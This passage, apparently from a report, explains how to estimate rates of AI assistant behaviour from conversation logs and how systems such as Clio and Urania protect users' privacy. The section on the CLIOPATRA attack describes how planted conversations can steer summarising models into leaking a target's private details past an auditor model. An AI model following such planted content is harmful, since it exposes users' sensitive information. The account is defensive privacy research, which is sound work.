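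Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the models, prompts and tests before they see any results, and report every combination they try. In the tenant study, three models and four wordings of the definition would give twelve rates. If all twelve lay between 1.0% and 1.3%, the choice of model and wording would hardly matter. If they ranged from 0.4% to 3%, a single published figure of 1.2% would be misleading, however narrow its confidence interval. The range doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share, so researchers still have to compare the models' labels with human ones.

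### Correcting a rate with a random hand-labelled sample

Researchers usually have people label some conversations to find out how accurate a classifier is. They can also use those labels to correct the rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simple way to do this. The classifier labels a large sample, and both the classifier and people label a smaller one. The difference between the two in the small sample shows how far the classifier's rate is off:

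corrected rate = classifier's rate in the large sample − (classifier's rate in the small sample − human rate in the small sample)

Suppose the classifier finds that the assistant gives in to the user in 12% of 100,000 conversations. People label another 1,000, drawn at random from the same logs, and find 90 cases. The classifier flags 75 of those 90 and misses 15, but it also raises 50 false alarms, so it flags 125 in total. Its rate in this sample is 12.5%, which is 3.5 percentage points above the 9% that people found. Subtracting 3.5 points from the original 12% gives a corrected rate of 8.5%.

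The 95% confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the classifier's errors / size of the small sample + variance of the classifier's labels / size of the large sample)

In the example, this comes to 1.6 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given 9%, plus or minus 1.8 points, so the classifier's 100,000 labels improved the estimate about as much as 260 more human labels would have. If the classifier had raised only ten false alarms and missed only five cases in the small sample, the interval would have shrunk to plus or minus 0.8 points, and matching that with human labels alone would have taken more than 4,000 extra. The gain from the large sample depends almost entirely on the classifier's accuracy.

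A poor classifier can make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, fixes this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the classifier. A weight of zero gives the estimate from human labels alone.

The method requires no assumptions about how the classifier works or what mistakes it makes, but it depends on how the researcher collects the data. In the basic version, both samples have to come from the same population, so labels from WildChat can't correct a rate for Claude's users. As in any validation, the researcher also can't use the small sample to write or adjust the classifier's prompt.

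### Reading some conversations more often than others

A simple random sample is wasteful when most conversations are uninteresting. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers read some kinds of conversation more often than others. It first predicts the human label for each conversation from the language model's label and any other useful information, such as length or language. The predictions come from a small statistical model trained on the human labels, and it never predicts a conversation that it was trained on. Each conversation then gets a corrected value:

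- If nobody read the conversation, the value is the prediction.
- If somebody read it, the value is the prediction + (human label − prediction) / (chance that this conversation had of being read).

The average of these values is the corrected rate. Suppose people read one conversation in 100, and the prediction for one of them is 1 (the assistant gave in) but the human label is 0. Its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.01, or −99. The value is this extreme because the conversation also stands in for about 99 unread ones in which the prediction may be wrong in the same way. Researchers can also use the corrected values to compare groups, and the correction then removes errors that fall mostly on one group, such as those in the Japanese example.

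To correct a classifier's rate with human labels, the researcher must know each conversation's chance of being chosen for labelling, and that chance must be above zero for every conversation. If the labellers never see Japanese conversations, for instance, no calculation can correct the classifier's mistakes in Japanese. The method also requires the whole collection to be available from the start, so labels from April can't safely correct a rate for August.

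Egami and colleagues tested the method on various social science datasets. In one set of 500 texts, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy. Estimates of the share of misinformation based on the model's labels alone were off by nine percentage points, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. After correction with 100 expert labels, the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for estimates from the expert labels alone.

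That gain is real but small, and Baumann and colleagues are more doubtful that corrections are worthwhile. In their tests, corrected estimates produced far fewer false differences than uncorrected ones but could miss real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

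The two sets of results are compatible. Corrected intervals reflect the actual uncertainty, and they are often too wide to show a difference. Whether it is worse to miss a real difference or report a false one depends on the use. A team watching for new harms might accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real increase. Someone planning to publish a claim that one assistant gives in more than another should worry more about reporting a false difference.

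For rare harms, however, human labels alone are impractical. If there are 76 cases in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain fewer than one on average. Combining the classifier with unequal sampling works better. People could read all 168 flagged conversations, confirming the 68 true cases, and a random 4,000 of the 99,832 others. Each missed case they found among the 4,000 would count as about 25, because they would have read about one in 25 of the unflagged conversations.

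With only eight missed cases, there is a 72% chance that the 4,000 conversations would contain none of them. The corrected number would then be 68, and the usual formula would give a confidence interval that is far too narrow, because the sample contains no missed cases. If a random sample of n conversations contains no cases, the rate in the group it was drawn from is probably below 3/n. For 4,000 conversations, that allows up to 75 missed cases, so the researcher could report between 68 and about 143 cases in 100,000. This range is wide, but it excludes zero, which the Rogan–Gladen formula could not do even with 10,000 hand-checked conversations.

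All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the labellers all apply a code too rarely, as Liu and colleagues found with some codes, the correction can remove real cases from the classifier's count and make the rate less accurate. Comparing their labels with those of a second group who did not train with them could show whether this is happening.

Access is often the bigger obstacle. Conversations that users have sent as feedback or agreed to share are not a random sample of the logs, so neither method guarantees a correct result with them. If nobody is allowed to read a random sample, the researcher can still publish the classifier's rate alongside corrected rates for several plausible false-alarm rates. If the classifier flagged 168 of 100,000 conversations, for example, readers would see that the true number might be 20 or 131.

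## Privacy protections and outside checks on the results

The best checks on a cluster or a rate require someone to read the conversations, which privacy rules usually prevent. These rules protect users but also limit which patterns researchers can see and which mistakes anyone can find.

### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Clio has four layers of protection against releasing such information:

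1. The summarising model leaves identifying details out of each summary.
2. The software drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The prompt for describing clusters repeats the instruction to leave out private details.
4. Another prompted model, the auditor, reads each description and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

The second layer counts accounts as well as conversations because one person might have had 300 conversations about the same divorce.

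The auditor rates text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody) and accepts scores of 3 or above. A request for a jingle for a named start-up scores 2. An invitation to visit the writer in Springfield, Ohio, scores 3, because it only narrows the writer down to several thousand people. Tamkin and colleagues also used the auditor to measure the effect of the other layers on 5,000 conversations.

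| Stage | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries | About 1.5% |
| Cluster descriptions | None (nearly all scored 5, a few scored 4) |

The test of the auditor used 1,237 real descriptions. About half were unaltered, and the rest had invented private details added, such as names and addresses. The auditor was right 98% of the time, so it can detect the kinds of detail its designers thought to insert. If it misses some other kind, the measurement on the 5,000 conversations would have missed it too. Those conversations may also have produced few clusters. At 100 conversations per cluster, there would be only 50 descriptions, and finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

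When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the audit and the minimum cluster sizes, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Anthropic's help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, mentions this "different version of Clio" only after describing the protections for research.

### What the protections hide

Minimum cluster sizes remove rare patterns, including some that matter for safety. At the rate that *Who's in Charge?* reported for severe reality distortion potential, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 cases. If the minimum were 200, researchers would not see these cases as a separate cluster, even if k-means grouped them all together.

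A classifier would not necessarily help, because Anthropic also withholds counts that cover fewer than its minimum number of users. Readers can recover a withheld count by subtraction only when a single category is missing. For example, if a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high".

Leaving proper nouns out of the summaries also removes useful detail, such as the brand of insulin pump an assistant gave dangerous advice about. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their privacy measures may hide some important clusters, including discussions of certain public figures and organisations.

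### The CLIOPATRA attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could get private information through these layers. In the attack, first described in March 2026, the attacker already knows a few facts about a target. The attacker plants conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the models reveal the target's details in the cluster's description. The attacker then only has to read the published descriptions.

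They attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations, which were the targets, with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the user in each target conversation, and tried to work out the user's disease. A model that guessed from those facts alone was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Attacker always answers: share correct | Attacker answers only when confident: share answered | Share of confident answers correct |
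|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the prompts, protected the targets best. Larger samples also helped, because the planted conversations were less likely to be grouped with the target's. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed with Claude models fell from 26% in a sample of 1,000 to 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. The average user would therefore be fairly safe in a large study, but the attacker could still be certain about the few people whose disease appeared.

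Across the four model families, the auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a target's disease. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. But the details in each description, though harmless individually, together pointed to one person.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and described improvements it was considering. The two sides disagree mainly about how feasible the attack is. The experiments always included the target's conversation and the planted ones in the sample. If Anthropic instead sampled one conversation in 1,000, the target's would have a 0.1% chance of selection, and an attacker who needed 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to send about 49,000. Anthropic adds that it publishes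 the sampling period only after a study, and that its staff review every description before release. It calls such an attack possible but says the effort would be far out of proportion to the reward.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations. They also showed that an attacker can disguise the leaked information as an innocent topic, which would make human review less reliable. They point out that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's published threat analysis covers planted conversations and dishonest researchers separately, but not a researcher who tells an accomplice what to plant.

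Planted conversations could also distort a study's findings without exposing anyone. Anthropic considers this impractical too. It probably is for common topics, since making a topic 1% of a sample would require producing about 1% of the traffic, but small clusters are more vulnerable. The automated accounts that asked for search-engine keywords formed a large cluster without trying to influence research, and requiring a minimum number of accounts does little to stop people who control many.

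### The Imperial College audit

Before releasing data from its 2026 trial with outside researchers, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to break the privacy protections. The lab received the clusters and Anthropic's description of the harms to look for, which included linking a named person to a conversation, inferring a sensitive fact about someone, and exposing a small group or a company's secret plans. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available.

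The testers could not identify any user and found no violation of the standard Anthropic had set. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because its description kept distinctive phrases from the tool. This exposed nobody, since many unrelated people use the project, but it showed that the models had not removed all the original wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, change how it generates descriptions, and run the testers' method itself on future releases. Larger minimums will also hide more of the rare patterns that safety researchers look for.

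The audit is good evidence that this release was safe from people who work only with published data. It doesn't contradict *CLIOPATRA*, because the testers never planted conversations. The audit covered only privacy, and nobody from Imperial checked whether the categories described the conversations correctly.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one record. Imagine two datasets that are identical except that only one includes the tenant's conversation about her last month's rent. A system is differentially private if, for every possible result:

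probability with her conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. When δ is zero, an ε of 1 means including the tenant can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, while an ε of 10 raises that to about 22,000 times. Systems meet the limit by adding random noise to their calculations.

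Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google that applies this to a pipeline like Clio's:

1. It finds the centres of the clusters with a version of k-means that adds noise.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
3. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster.
4. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
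5. A model writes the description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation or summary.

A planted instruction therefore cannot directly enter the description. However, the keywords would omit much of what a safety researcher needs. For example, "rent", "deposit" and "advice" could describe the tenant's cluster whether or not the assistant gave in.

Liu and colleagues compared the system with a simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The table gives the share of topics in the ordinary descriptions that also appeared in the private ones.

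| Protection | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with very low privacy protection to 300 with high protection. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the noisy clustering, which left many cluster centres far from any conversations. The noise in cluster sizes had little effect by comparison. At the setting they used, it would change a count of 601 by three or less about 97% of the time.

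The first increase in privacy protection, from very low to low, removed 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. This suggests the system was losing particular kinds of conversation rather than a random selection, though the test could not show which kinds. Such a loss is especially bad for safety research because the missing conversations may include unusual harms.

Model judges nevertheless preferred the private descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak reassurance, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored each description separately as a summary of a conversation. A short, clear description can also win a comparison even when whole topics are missing from the rest of the descriptions.

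Later designs lose less information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions that analysts want to answer. The system sorts each conversation into categories relevant to those questions, then releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. At ε = 1, a model using only the released material answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% for Urania.

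The comparison favours the newer system, which is designed to answer such questions, whereas Urania is designed for open-ended browsing. Accuracy also fell to 53% when ε rose to 5, although weaker privacy protection should raise it, so differences of ten points may mean little. The system also failed to reproduce long sequences of topics within a conversation. Chen and colleagues leave for future work how well it would discover patterns that nobody had thought to ask about, and finding such patterns is the main reason for clustering.

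Google has used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of prompts for making and editing images, uses it partly because its privacy protection doesn't depend on a model removing every private detail.

When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania running on Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct with ε at 25, and 65% with ε at 50, compared with 100% for Clio. Those are very weak privacy settings, so stricter ones should protect better. (Kairouz, who works at Google, helped write *CLIOPATRA*, *Urania* and *SHIP*, so he has a stake in these comparisons with Anthropic's system.) Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so if the tenant had 30 conversations about her debts, the limit for all of them together would be 30 times ε.

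Fixed categories may be a simpler compromise. OpenAI sorts messages into predefined labels and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think this approach gives an attacker less usable information than free-form descriptions do, though they believe rare combinations of labels could still expose someone. They have not tested an attack on this approach.

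### The 2026 trial with outside researchers

The trial that Imperial audited began in February 2026. Anthropic chose three groups it already knew and trusted to cope with an unfinished programme: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Each group wrote its own research questions and designed its own study. Anthropic's staff helped phrase the questions so the system could run them, and its lawyers and privacy staff approved the final versions after the groups tried them on WildChat.

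Each group then received results from its own random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The samples excluded business customers. METR's sample came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It covered the weeks before and after a model release so that METR could compare the two periods.

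The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could otherwise publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic paid for the runs and asked the groups to correct some descriptions of how its system works.

Its staff read every open-ended cluster before handing it over and removed or edited some of them.

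| Group | Clusters removed or edited | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse and edited only those that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the groups which clusters it had changed and why. The edited clusters are a small share, but they are the ones that someone studying how safeguards fail would need to see in full.

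The Oxford figures exclude the facet that Anthropic withdrew because it suspected a misphrased prompt. Anthropic noticed the problem because the descriptions looked suspicious, so it would probably have missed a misphrased prompt that produced believable ones.

In their full report, Shao and colleagues, the Stanford group, found that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. People led the collaboration in 72% of conversations, and the assistant did some teaching in 67% of those assessed. Anthropic's announcement gives the first result as "over half of Claude conversations", without saying that it covers only conversations that could be assessed. The 67% is less surprising if a brief explanation counts as teaching.

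The group also found that friction was common and often useful, because a poor first attempt led people to clarify what they wanted. The logs are good evidence that people revised their requests, but they can't show whether the finished work was better in use.

Oxford had released only early results when Anthropic announced the trial in August 2026. In those results, users tended to express positive feelings when Claude was warm, push back when it refused or disagreed, and engage intellectually when it was eccentric. It is unclear which side influenced the other, since a cheerful user may draw out a warmer reply. Claude also rated both the user's feelings and the assistant's behaviour from the same text, so a generally friendly conversation could have raised both ratings. The researchers found that users' states, such as absorption and frustration, formed patterns much like those in a separate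 study of web browsing, which gives the results some outside support.

METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers considerably more time than older ones, but these results depend on Claude's time estimates. People may also give a new model different tasks, which would complicate a comparison of time savings before and after its release.

### Who controls the evidence

Critics object that AI companies decide what the public learns about their products. In an August 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford doctoral student Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." A company could publish a reassuring study and withhold an alarming one without outsiders knowing that the second existed.

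Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that people agreed to share. It covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models from several companies, dated from 2023 to 2025. Shayne Longpre, who led the work with Reuel, told Guo that every company's report is incomplete, because the reports tended to miss differences between models. But the collection is small for studying rare harms. At the rate for severe reality distortion potential in *Who's in Charge?*, it would contain about 19 cases.

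The companies' main defence is privacy. Anthropic argues that exposing users' private information could do serious harm, while publishing nothing would leave everyone else uninformed. It therefore releases aggregates, and has published on Hugging Face the exact results that the three groups received. Tamkin and colleagues add that publishing usage figures can help a company's competitors. Anthropic also concedes part of the critics' case, saying that a company's own analyses often answer the company's questions, and that real oversight needs outside researchers who choose their own questions.

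The trial addresses the complaint about who asks the questions, at least for three groups that Anthropic selected, but only partly addresses Reuel's complaint about corroboration. Anthropic drew the samples, its model read and described the conversations, and its staff decided which clusters to release. Anyone can now check whether Stanford's conclusions follow from the clusters it received, but not whether those clusters match what people wrote.

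Outsiders could test that without reading private conversations. For example, an independent team could write several thousand conversations, including some in which the assistant gives in to a bad argument and some in which it accepts a good one. Anthropic could run these through the same system with a partner's questions, and the team could compare the resulting categories with what it had written. A poor score would show that a question was misleading before anyone published the results, although a good score would prove little, as with Clio's own test on invented conversations.
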